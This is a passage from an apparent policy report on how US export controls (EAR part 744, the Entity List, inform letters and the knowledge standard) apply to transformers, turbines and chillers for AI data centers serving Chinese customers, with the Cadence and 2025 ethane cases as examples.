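BIS did not define the "other commodities". Servers and network switches clearly fit, since a provider uses them to train models. A chiller is more doubtful because it only supports the training. But a policy statement can't narrow section 744.22, which covers any item subject to the EAR, so a chiller company that knew its customer was training models for Chinese military intelligence would have to comply with that section either way.

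### Military customers

A company that works for the Chinese armed forces is more likely to buy a 100-megawatt data center than an intelligence bureau is. Section 744.21, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, defines military end users to include the armed forces, the national police and any organization whose functions are intended to support making, running or maintaining military equipment. A Chinese AI company with large defense contracts might meet this definition.

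For Russia and Belarus, the control covers any item subject to the EAR. For China, it covers only the items in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, all of which have an entry on the Commerce Control List. Transformers, switchgear and chillers have no such entry. The supplement does include entry 2B999, which covers industrial pumps and stainless steel piping, and entry 9A991, which may cover some aeroderivative turbines.

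If the buyer in Order A were a military end user, the American pumps for its cooling loop would need a license, and the application would face a presumption of denial, but the chillers connected to the same loop would not need a license.

BIS publishes a list of military end users, but the list is incomplete for companies in China, so sellers have to judge for themselves whether an unlisted company is a military end user. For users outside China, such as the Malaysian operator in Order B, the section applies only to organizations that BIS has named.

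### Listing the customer

The Entity List lets BIS require a license without showing how a particular item will be used. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides whom to add. Under Section 744.11, *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, BIS can set the license requirement and review policy separately for each organization. An entry can cover all items subject to the EAR or only some.

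In April 2021, BIS added seven Chinese supercomputing organizations to the Entity List, including the national centers in Wuxi and Zhengzhou. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says they were added for buying US-origin items for work that supported China's military, its modernization or its weapons of mass destruction programs. The entries cover all items subject to the EAR, so an American chiller for the Wuxi center needs a license. The same chiller usually doesn't need one if it is going to an unlisted company's AI cluster, even a much larger one.

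BIS could list the buyer in Order A in the same way, and every American transformer, pump and circuit breaker for the site would then need a license. But the buyer could get around the listing by placing its next order through a new subsidiary. BIS can also list an address, as it has done for shell companies that share offices in Hong Kong. This might work even better against a data center, which can't move.

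In September 2025, BIS tried to cover subsidiaries with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the license requirements for listed organizations to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. If one listed company held 30 percent of the Malaysian operator in Order B and another held 25 percent, sellers would have to treat the operator as listed too.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. When that year ended in November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, the operator's ownership does not by itself create a license requirement for an American chiller, although it should make the seller look harder at the sale. If BIS brings the rule back, it will depend on who owns the operator,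 so a listed company that merely leases the building would not bring its landlord under the rule.

### Chip factories and supercomputers

In October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that these technologies were helping China modernize its military and develop weapons of mass destruction. The rule included new end-use controls, now in section 744.23. The controls for supercomputers and chip factories cover very different ranges of items.

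The supercomputer control applies to the operation, installation, maintenance and repair of a supercomputer in China, among other activities. Order A's data center would almost certainly count as one. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second with 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 to 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that speed and fit easily into that space, and Order A's site could run many times that number.

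The supercomputer paragraph in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers only chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components that fall under certain control list entries. It does not cover EAR99 equipment, so an EAR99 chiller is outside it even if the chiller helps to operate a supercomputer.

The direct product rule for supercomputers therefore has little effect on cooling. Even if it makes a foreign-built cooling unit subject to the EAR, this paragraph does not require a license for the unit.

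Some smaller parts of Order A might need a license, however. Operators monitor transformers and chillers with ordinary computers and network equipment, some of which fall under 4A994 or 5A992. These are low-level entries for computers and encryption products, and the supercomputer paragraph covers both. If running the cooling system counts as operating the supercomputer, American control-room computers for Order A need a license even though the chillers they control do not.

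The chip factory control has no such limit. It covers any item subject to the EAR when the exporter knows that a customer will use it to develop or produce chips at a factory in China that makes advanced chips. Advanced chips are, broadly, logic chips of the 16-nanometer generation or newer and comparably advanced memory chips. An American transformer can therefore need a license for a Chinese chip factory but not for a Chinese supercomputer that draws as much power.

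The difference probably reflects how the two kinds of site work. A supercomputer's performance depends mainly on its processors and the connections between them, which BIS could identify by control list entry. A chip factory uses thousands of machines, chemicals and spare parts, and any list of them would leave something out. Section 744.23 also has an intermediate scope. For factories that build certain chipmaking machines, it covers any item on the Commerce Control List, which would include an industrial pump but not a transformer.

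Even at a chip factory, the transformer needs a license under this control only if the customer will use it in "development" or "production". The EAR defines "production" as all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, testing and quality assurance. The definition does not mention power or cooling.

BIS read the term broadly in the Bosch case. A chiller that holds an etching machine at a precise temperature seems close enough to manufacturing to qualify. A device that protects the machine from voltage dips, which can ruin the wafers inside, might also qualify. A substation that also supplies offices and a canteen is less closely tied to manufacturing. But the chip factory paragraph omits operation, installation and maintenance, which the supercomputer paragraph mentions, so a seller could argue that BIS left out equipment that only keeps the building running.

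The Exyte case does not settle this question, because BIS relied on the Entity List in that case. A seller with a large order for an unlisted chip factory would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The control also excludes assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level, so a chiller for a plant that only packages finished chips does not need a license under this control.

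### American companies selling foreign equipment

Most of part 744 applies to items, but section 744.6 applies to "US persons", who include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. They need a license to support weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence activities, even if no item involved is subject to the EAR. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* lists shipping, financing and servicing among the forms of support. An American technician could therefore need a license to repair a Swedish turbine at a data center they knew was serving Chinese military intelligence.

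BIS has extended this section to advanced chip factories. An American company needs a license to ship a foreign-made item that is outside the EAR to a Chinese-headquartered company's factory in China if the American company knows that the factory makes advanced chips and will use the item to develop or produce chips. The same applies to anyone who authorizes the shipment or services the item.

GE Vernova would need a license for its headquarters to approve the sale of a French-built turbine for such a factory if the turbine counted as used in production, even if it contained too little controlled American content to be subject to the EAR. Siemens Energy, a German company, could sell the factory a German-built turbine without one if the turbine was outside the EAR. The control exempts Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a close partner country, unless Chinese owners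 hold a majority. An American sales manager at Siemens Energy would therefore not need a personal license, but an American engineer at a Chinese turbine manufacturer might.

BIS has not extended section 744.6 to supercomputers or AI data centers in this way. If GE Vernova sold the French turbine for Order A instead, its American nationality would matter only if it knew the site supported weapons or military intelligence.

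### How BIS decides applications

Under the weapons controls, BIS denies a license if it finds that the export would make a material contribution to a weapons program. For military and military-intelligence customers in China, it applies a presumption of denial. The Entity List states the license review policy for each entry.

The standard for chip factories is more favorable to sellers of ordinary equipment. BIS presumes it will refuse applications to supply companies headquartered in China and approve applications to supply companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless those companies are majority Chinese-owned. For example, a South Korean company's memory chip factory in China could expect approval for American chillers, but a Chinese competitor could not.

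BIS drops the presumption of denial and reviews an application case by case when a foreign-made item that needs no license under the section can do the same job. For power and cooling equipment, such an item nearly always exists. TBEA makes large transformers in China, and a Swedish turbine can be outside the EAR. An American applicant could point to these alternatives, and BIS would then consider the technology involved, the customer, the applicant's compliance plans and any existing contract.

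This exception makes sense because refusing to export an American transformer achieves little if the buyer can install a Chinese one. But the standard is about function and does not mention delivery times. A foreign turbine that would arrive four years later than an American one still performs the same function, though it is hardly equivalent for a developer trying to open a data center quickly.

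In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some AI chips, open to applicants who meet a set of conditions. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. An application to send H200s to a Chinese data center can now get the same kind of review as one to send a transformer to a Chinese chip factory.

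### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Section 744.24, in force since November 19, 2026, leaves much of that position in place and controls the chips rather than the cloud service.

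The control applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of the chips that Order B's data center could run.

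According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer across several buildings. Suppose a Chinese company rented 300 H100s at each of three Malaysian sites. Each site would supply about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites were linked, the total of about 14 million would exceed it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese companies from the rest.

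The control also applies when a data center changes its customers. The EAR treats a change of end use within a country as a "transfer," even if the item doesn't move. If a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later leases 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license at that point. This is true even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

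According to Morrison Foerster, a company also can't rely on the *de minimis* rule for covered US-origin chips inside a foreign-made product when it knows of a prohibited end use. The Swedish turbine was outside US jurisdiction because exporters leave part 744 out when they calculate American content. BIS no longer allows that for chips in data centers, so it could presumably do something similar for turbines.

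An equipment supplier can't tell from the hardware whether the exception for recommender systems applies, because the same chips and chillers can be used to train a language model. BIS reviews applications under the section case by case.

Order B's chips would need a license even if the operator had no Chinese tenant, unless the operator is exempt. In the same rule, BIS imposed a license requirement on advanced chips for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

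None of this applies to power and cooling equipment. Under section 744.24, a company can sell Order B's turbines, transformers and chillers without a license, even if it knows that the data center will serve a Chinese company and has no license for its chips.

BIS might be able to change that for individual sellers by letter. The inform clause in section 744.23 lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that a customer will use it in one of the section's end uses. Those end uses include operating a supercomputer in China, so BIS could apply the clause to American chillers for Order A. It is less clear that BIS has the same power for Order B. Its summary of the November rule does not mention an inform clause in section 744.24, but a short summary could easily leave one out.

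The summary also lists no change to the supercomputer and chip factory paragraphs of section 744.23. But some of the section's wording on advanced chips may have changed because the November rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports that had amended the section.

A supplier to an unauthorized cluster could still violate General Prohibition Ten, in part 736 of the EAR, even if it complies with part 744. The prohibition forbids anyone to use, finance or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. If a data center contains smuggled Nvidia chips, the prohibition applies to work on those chips. A contractor who maintains the cold plates attached to the chips may be servicing them, while a company that sells a transformer for the edge of the site has a much stronger argument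 that it is not.

BIS has so far been cautious about disrupting data centers that are already running. In guidance issued in May 2026, it maintained that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China had already needed a license, even outside China. But Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance did not require "bona fide operators", a term BIS did not define, to stop using or servicing chips they already had until further notice.

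## What counts as knowing, and what an equipment seller can see

Most end-use controls in part 744 apply only when the seller knows about the prohibited use. If an American chiller company doesn't know that its unlisted customer works for Chinese military intelligence, it can ship without a license unless BIS has sent it an inform letter. A future rule on equipment for unauthorized clusters would probably depend on knowledge too, so its reach would be limited by what equipment companies can learn about their customers' data centers.

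### Awareness of a high probability

The EAR's definition of knowledge starts with the obvious case, a company that is certain or nearly certain of a fact. It also includes awareness of a high probability that the fact exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it already knew or willfully avoided finding out more. (EU law has its own tests of awareness and suspicion.)

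Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, compare this with US anti-bribery law, which adopted the same test in 1988, eight years before the EAR did. Under that law, the test covers an executive who suspects that a consultant will pass a fee on to a minister and deliberately avoids asking. In one case they discuss, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and especially common in sales of state companies. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he had put shell companies between them. Together, these facts showed that he was aware of a high probability of bribery, though none of them proved a particular bribe.

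The EAR doesn't put a percentage on "high probability", and the test concerns what the company was actually aware of, which may be less than a careful company would have noticed. BIS (2004) proposed a stricter test based on what a reasonable person would have known, with a safe harbor for companies that took certain precautions, but BIS never adopted it. A seller that carelessly misses a clue therefore has a better defense than it would have under the proposal.

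It can also be hard to say when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog has criticized the definition for leaving this open. BIS says it can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a technician's discovery may count even if the export compliance office never hears of it.

### When a seller has to ask

BIS sets out the steps for sellers in its "know your customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. A seller first looks for red flags, which are odd circumstances suggesting that the goods may be going to an improper use, user or country. If it finds one, it has to inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. If there is a good explanation, it can ship. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a license application. A company that ships with a red flag unexplained risks BIS treating it as having known.

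Without a red flag, the seller generally has no duty to inquire and can take the customer's word about the end use. But it can't protect itself by avoiding information that might reveal a problem. BIS gives the example of a company telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where a product is going. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually counts it against the company when setting a penalty.

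Some of BIS's red flags apply well to electrical equipment. One example is an order for 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. A transformer maker might see a similar mismatch at higher voltages. Malaysia's transmission grid runs at 132 kilovolts in many places where China's would run at 110, so a maker should question an order for a 110-kilovolt transformer for a Malaysian site. Another red flag is an order from a distributor for equipment that the maker normally customizes for the end user or installs itself. BIS wrote this one with chipmaking machines in mind, but it applies equally to large transformers.

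These checks would help catch a transformer secretly bound for China, but they would not help with Order B, in which the equipment goes where the buyer said it would.

### Chip sellers ask about power

In May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed 11 more red flags for companies that sell advanced chips and servers. One is a data center that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. A buyer that doesn't have the power and cooling to run thousands of servers may well be planning to send them somewhere else.

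BIS also advised chip sellers to get a written statement that the data center has this infrastructure, and ideally to visit the site or use an independent auditor. Its threshold for closer scrutiny is 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 8,000 H100 chips and their supporting equipment use. Orders A and B are each for a site ten times as large.

Another red flag for a chip seller is a cloud provider that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. In Order B, an equipment seller would also need to ask where users are headquartered, but BIS does not appear to have told equipment sellers to do so. Transformer companies also have no instructions to check for chips, although chip companies have instructions to check for transformers.

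Later publications from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do not seem to have changed this. In its November 2026 rule, BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters, including checks for direct and indirect ownership by persons in China. This requirement does not cover equipment suppliers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* points out that these suppliers must still follow the general know-your-customer steps, even when their goods are EAR99.

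The rule may help equipment sellers indirectly. Order B's operator will now have to investigate its own tenants before it can get advanced chips, and a chiller company could ask to see the results. But the results may come too late, because developers order large transformers a year or more before a site opens, often before they have signed a tenant, and the chips usually arrive last.

### What the order shows

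A supplier needs detailed engineering information to build the right machine. This information is typically more revealing for equipment that sits closer to the chips.

| Supplier | What it normally learns | What it can infer about the computing |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Site, grid voltage, capacity, delivery date | Very little; a large factory could need the same unit |
| Gas turbines | Total load, spare capacity, fuel supply, start date; often operating data under a service contract | The site's scale; later, perhaps, that it trains AI models |
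| Switchgear and UPS | Load of each hall, redundancy, minutes of battery backup | That it is a data center, and roughly how dense |
| Chillers | Heat load, water temperatures, redundancy, local climate | Whether the servers probably use liquid cooling |
| Liquid-cooling plant | Heat per rack, coolant flow, number of racks | That the racks hold AI chips or similar hardware |
| Cold plates | Size, shape and heat output of the chip | Often the exact chip |

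Gas turbine makers may learn more after the sale. The chips in a large training run tend to start and pause together, which can make the site's power demand swing sharply within seconds. Generators and batteries have to handle those swings, so a developer may ask for equipment that can. A supplier that gets such a request, or sees the swings in its monitoring data, has good reason to think that the site trains AI models, though it still doesn't know whose models they are.

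The suppliers in the table also don't need to know the tenant's name, or whether the chips have a license, to do their jobs. BIS doesn't publish the individual licenses it grants, so an equipment company can't look up whether the chips have one. A cold plate maker may know the exact chip model but not whether the chips reached Malaysia legally.

### Order B from first inquiry to shipment

Selling chillers for Order B does not currently require a license just because the tenant is Chinese. But suppose BIS extended section 744.24, its control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, to power and cooling equipment. An American chiller company would then need a license if it knew that the data center would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China.

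In January, the Malaysian developer asks for a quote on 60 chillers. The company checks the developer's name against the government's lists and finds no match. The developer says it hasn't signed a tenant, which is true. There is no red flag, and the company has no duty to investigate further.

In March, the developer's engineers send a specification with racks of 130 kilowatts each. The company can now be fairly sure that the building is for AI, because very little else runs at that density. But this doesn't establish that the sale needs a license, since the data center could be for American or Malaysian customers.

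In May, the developer leases the building to the company headquartered in China. The developer has no obligation to tell its chiller supplier, and the lease may well forbid it. If the supplier ships the first 20 chillers in June without knowing about the lease, it has not broken the rule, even though the prohibited use is by then all but certain. According to Morrison Foerster, whether section 744.24 applies depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction.

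In July, two of the tenant's engineers come to the factory to watch a chiller test and give the project manager business cards from a Chinese cloud company. This is probably the supplier's first red flag. The engineers could be consultants, or their employer could be taking only a small part of the building. But a small part would be enough to reach the threshold, because the roughly 760 H100s required draw less than one megawatt with their supporting equipment, and a single chiller could cool them all.

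The supplier now has to inquire before it ships the other 40 chillers. The developer replies that its customer is a company registered in Singapore and that the site will comply with all applicable laws. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle the question, because the rule depends on where a tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered, so the supplier has to ask about the parent. If the developer won't answer, that is another red flag, and the supplier should apply for a license or withdraw.

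If the engineers had never visited, all 60 chillers might have shipped without anyone asking questions, and the developer would not have had to lie.

It would take a greater risk by giving a misleading answer. BIS's *Part 764* forbids anyone to mislead the US government or conceal material facts from it, directly or through another person, in connection with an export subject to the EAR. The tenant's identity would be material once a license requirement depended on it. A written certificate would also give the supplier some protection if the tenant later changed, because representations covered by this provision remain in effect and the person who made them must report material changes to BIS.

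Under a rule limited to unauthorized clusters, a supplier that knew the tenant was Chinese would still have to find out whether the data center had a license to serve it.

### How BIS proved what Cadence knew

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its customers in China included the Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In February 2015, BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List over its use of American parts in supercomputers. CSCC was an alias for the university, but BIS did not list that name until 2022. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying CSCC until September 2020, through 56 sales and loans worth about $45 million.

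The evidence in BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* came mostly from people doing their ordinary jobs:

- A few months after the listing, an employee warned colleagues by email to be careful about what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive".
- Sales staff asked for training invitations for people from CSCC. The subsidiary addressed the letters to them at the university's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay their expenses.
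- Technicians installed equipment on the university's campus. One described it as a "military based campus", and another noted that it had no email or internet access.
- A credit manager found no financial records for CSCC after years of checks and wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English".

The customer's recorded address did not exist, but it differed by only one syllable from an address on the campus. In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited end user was involved. Sales continued for another 20 months, until lawyers in the United States examined the account more closely and stopped the sales.

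Cadence admitted the conduct and agreed to a civil penalty of about $95 million. It also agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the total, including criminal penalties and forfeiture, at more than $140.6 million. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* describes the case as a response to members of Congress who criticized BIS in 2024 for not using the full definition of knowledge.

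BIS may be reading that definition broadly. It accused Cadence's subsidiary of having reason to know or "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". The quoted wording is close to the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed in 2004 but did not adopt. Because Cadence settled, no court decided whether such awareness would have been enough on its own.

A turbine or chiller company has people in similar positions. Its field engineers may spend months at a site, its finance staff check who is paying, and its salespeople eat with the customer. If the buyer in Order A were a front for a Chinese military university, the company could easily end up with a file like Cadence's. Order B is harder for BIS because the chiller company's customer is a real Malaysian developer, and the fact that matters is in that developer's contract with someone else, whereas Cadence's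 staff had dealt directly with the prohibited user for years.

### Servicing goods after a violation

Two of the 61 violations in the Cadence case came after the company had stopped selling to CSCC. Cadence agreed to move CSCC's software, chip designs and hardware to Phytium, a closely linked company that was not yet on the Entity List. It transferred the software and designs but dropped the hardware transfer after an internal review. BIS charged Cadence under General Prohibition Ten because the items had already reached CSCC illegally and Cadence had reason to know that.

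The prohibition covers selling, moving, storing and servicing goods. Under BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, no license exception applies.

For equipment makers, this prohibition matters most when the equipment needed a license. Suppose BIS had listed the buyer in Order A and a distributor had sold that buyer an American turbine without a license. The turbine would need inspections, software updates and new blades for decades. If the manufacturer knew about the illegal sale, each service visit could be a new violation. BIS also treats doubts about an item's license history as a red flag when a customer asks for maintenance. A buyer that obtained a turbine illegally might therefore struggle to get the manufacturer's help in keeping it running.

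If the turbine is legal and only the chips are smuggled, General Prohibition Ten is a weaker basis for a case, but BIS could try to argue that the supplier aided or abetted a violation, which part 764 also forbids. An operator that knowingly uses smuggled chips is committing a violation, and a company that knew about the chips and supplied the power to run them might arguably be aiding it. BIS does not appear to have publicly brought a case on this theory, and the company would need to know far more than equipment suppliers usually do.

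The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum has been $374,474 since January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). Baker McKenzie reports that the government did not adjust it for inflation for 2026. The maximum for illegally selling a $20 million turbine would be $40 million. The fixed sum applies only to transactions below about $187,000, such as small spare parts.

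Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also deny a company the right to export or receive anything subject to the EAR. For a manufacturer that relies on American parts, that could do more harm than a fine. Peters, a BIS official quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, considers the existing financial penalties insufficient.

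### Does the test reward not asking?

Suppose two American chiller companies bid for Order B under the hypothetical rule. One asks every developer who its tenants are. It learns about the Chinese company and has to apply for a license, which could delay delivery or end in a refusal. The other never asks and wins the order.

Defenders of the knowledge test can reply that willful avoidance counts as knowledge. If the second company had stopped asking about tenants when the rule came out, or told its project managers not to look at visitors' business cards, BIS could treat it as having known. It would then be worse off than if it had asked and applied for a license.

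But BIS describes self-blinding as cutting off information that reaches a firm "in the normal course of business". Chiller companies don't normally learn tenants' names, and transformer companies are even less likely to. If the second bidder followed the industry's usual practice and no red flag came up, it would have had no duty to ask. The willful-blindness rule answers the objection well for suppliers of liquid cooling and for turbine companies with engineers on site, who regularly come across clues, but poorly for most other equipment.

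BIS could strengthen it without rewriting the definition of knowledge. Carlson and Huneke list eight sets of published red flags and argue that exporters can hardly claim to be unaware of risks the government has described so often. If a license requirement existed and BIS announced that an unnamed tenant at a site above 10 megawatts was a red flag, the second bidder would also have to ask who the tenant was. Many developers would truthfully answer that they didn't have one yet, and sellers would need advice on what to do next, which might be hard to get. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

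## Government letters that impose a license requirement on one company

Even if chillers for Order B required a license, the seller might ship all 60 without learning who the tenant was. BIS may know more, from intelligence or from another company's license application. It can use an inform letter to notify the chiller company that the sale needs a license, and the requirement then applies regardless of what the company knew about the tenant.

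### How a letter works

Several of the end-use sections in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain an inform clause, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must base each letter on an end use or type of customer from one of those sections. Under section 744.23, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that a customer will use the goods for one of the section's end uses or divert them to one. The EAR doesn't define "unacceptable". BIS doesn't have to show that the seller suspected anything or that the customer has done anything wrong.

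Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. It can be oral, but written notice must follow within two working days.

The recipient must then stop the specified exports until it gets a license. This can apply even to goods that have already left the country. In *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), BIS added a sentence forbidding a company to continue a shipment that is in transit when the notice arrives. The sentence refers to letters under the weapons controls and the US persons control, but not to letters under sections 744.21 or 744.23. But BIS has since taken much the same position under section 744.21 by treating an export as incomplete until the ship unloads. A large transformer can spend weeks at sea, so BIS could probably stop one on the way.

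To resume sales, the company applies for a license. If the letter rests on section 744.21, the application must include everything the company knows about the military end use or end user, which is difficult if the company knows of none. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the agency nine days for initial processing and gives any departments it consults 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the dispute can go through three committees and then to the President. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but time spent on some steps, such as checks on the customer abroad, doesn't count toward that limit.

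If BIS intends to refuse a license, it sends the company a notice with the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, its reasons. The notice also describes any changes to the application that would make BIS reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the company then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. It can argue in its response and its appeal that BIS was wrong about the risk, but it may have to do so without seeing the evidence.

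### Why a letter can cover a transformer

The inform clause in section 744.23 lets BIS require a license for "any item subject to the EAR" intended for the end uses in the supercomputer paragraph, even if the item is not on that paragraph's short list. BIS can therefore require a license for an American transformer that will help operate a supercomputer in China, although a seller that has not received a letter does not need one.

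The list of items still has a purpose even though BIS can go beyond it in a letter to one company. The list applies to every exporter in advance, including those that have to work out for themselves what their customers are doing. It makes sense for such a rule to be narrow and for BIS to have a broader power over companies it warns individually.

The recipient would have a better argument if it disputed how closely its product is connected to the computing. That argument would be stronger for a substation transformer that also supplies a nearby town than for a chiller that cools the servers, which is easy to describe as used in operating a supercomputer.

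The clause also refers to exports "to a certain end-user". BIS could name the buyer in Order A, but a letter covering every data center in China would fit those words less well. The inform clause in section 744.21, which concerns military uses and customers, does not contain that phrase. BIS used it in 2025 to stop exports of a common petrochemical to a whole country.

### The ethane letters

Ethane is a gas that processing plants separate from raw natural gas. Its main use is in petrochemical plants called crackers, which turn it into ethylene, a building block for plastics. In 2024 the United States exported about 492,000 barrels of ethane a day, 227,000 of them to China.

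On May 23, 2025, BIS notified Enterprise Products Partners, a Houston pipeline company with an export terminal on the Gulf Coast, that it needed a license to export ethane and butane, effective immediately. According to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated May 29, the requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere.

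BIS identified the goods by customs tariff code. It could do the same for large transformers, because the tariff schedule has a separate code for liquid-filled units above 10 MVA.

BIS told Enterprise that these exports posed an unacceptable risk of military use, "with a specific concern for their use in China's military-civil fusion strategy", which aims to share technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. In its account of the letter, Enterprise mentioned no particular plant, buyer or weapon. The exports could fall under the EAR's definition of a military end use, which includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the production of military equipment, because such equipment contains plastic, but that reasoning would let BIS restrict almost any industrial material.

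BIS soon dropped the license requirement for butane. OPIS's *US Ethane Exports at Risk after Enterprise Reveals Cargo Denials* notes that China could have bought butane elsewhere, mainly from the Middle East, while the United States was the only significant exporter of ethane.

Enterprise asked for emergency authorization to send China three cargoes of ethane, about 2.2 million barrels in total. Enterprise Products Partners' *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025) reports that BIS gave notice on June 3 that it intended to refuse. BIS sent a letter to Energy Transfer, a Dallas company, the same day. Energy Transfer's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the same military grounds, almost word for word.

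The letters to those two companies covered all US ethane exports to China. In June, the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *EIA forecasts new export licensing requirements will reduce U.S. ethane exports* (2025) traced these exports to two terminals, one belonging to each company. By June 16, seven very large ethane tankers, nearly a quarter of the world's fleet, were stalled along the Gulf Coast, two of them full. Two other ships that normally served China had gone to India instead, and Chinese crackers that could run only on ethane had shut down.

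American sellers also suffered. Strahan (2025) reported in *US ethane exports slump as China flows blocked* that the Texas price of ethane fell to a six-month low on June 5. The price recovered within days, partly because traders expected the dispute to be short.

On June 25 BIS partly relented. Enterprise Products Partners' *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date reproduces a letter allowing the company to load ethane, sail to China and anchor there, but not to unload. Energy Transfer received a similar letter. In *US Allows Ethane to be Shipped to China, But Not Unloaded*, Freifeld (2025) reports that a person familiar with the matter thought the companies were highly unlikely to ship on those terms. It might be hard to stop a tanker from unloading once it arrived, and the penalty for unloading could be twice the value of the cargo.

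BIS withdrew the license requirement for both companies on July 2, 40 days after the first letter. The June 3 refusals would not have become final until July 18, so Enterprise never had a chance to appeal them.

Estimates differ on how far exports fell. RBN Energy, a research firm, put total US ethane exports in June at 372,000 barrels a day, the low point of the episode. Bloomberg's *US Ethane Exports to China Plummet to Lowest Ever, Vortexa Says* (2025) put shipments to China at 57,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the 2024 rate. But OPIS's *Enterprise Reveals Potential Easing of Curbs on Ethane Exports to China* reported that this trade had stopped. Over a month, 57,000 barrels a day comes to about 1.7 million barrels, close to what the two full tankers held, so OPIS's report may leave out ships that had loaded but not sailed.

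The letters had no visible lasting effect on ethane export volumes. Exports recovered in July, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Natural gas plant liquids exports reached record highs in 2025* (2026) shows ethane exports up 19 percent for the year, with just over half going to China. Argus Media's *US ethane exports hit new peak in Aug* (2026) reports a record 814,000 barrels a day for August 2026, of which China took 618,000, or about three-quarters.

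### Chips, design software and reactor parts

The government had already sent Nvidia a notice of this kind that spring. On April 9, 2025, it told the company that a license was required to send the H20 chip to China, to the other countries in Country Group D:5, or to companies headquartered in any of them. According to NVIDIA (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely.

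The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. The evidence for this risk was more specific than the published grounds for the ethane letters. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that very likely broke the supercomputer rule.

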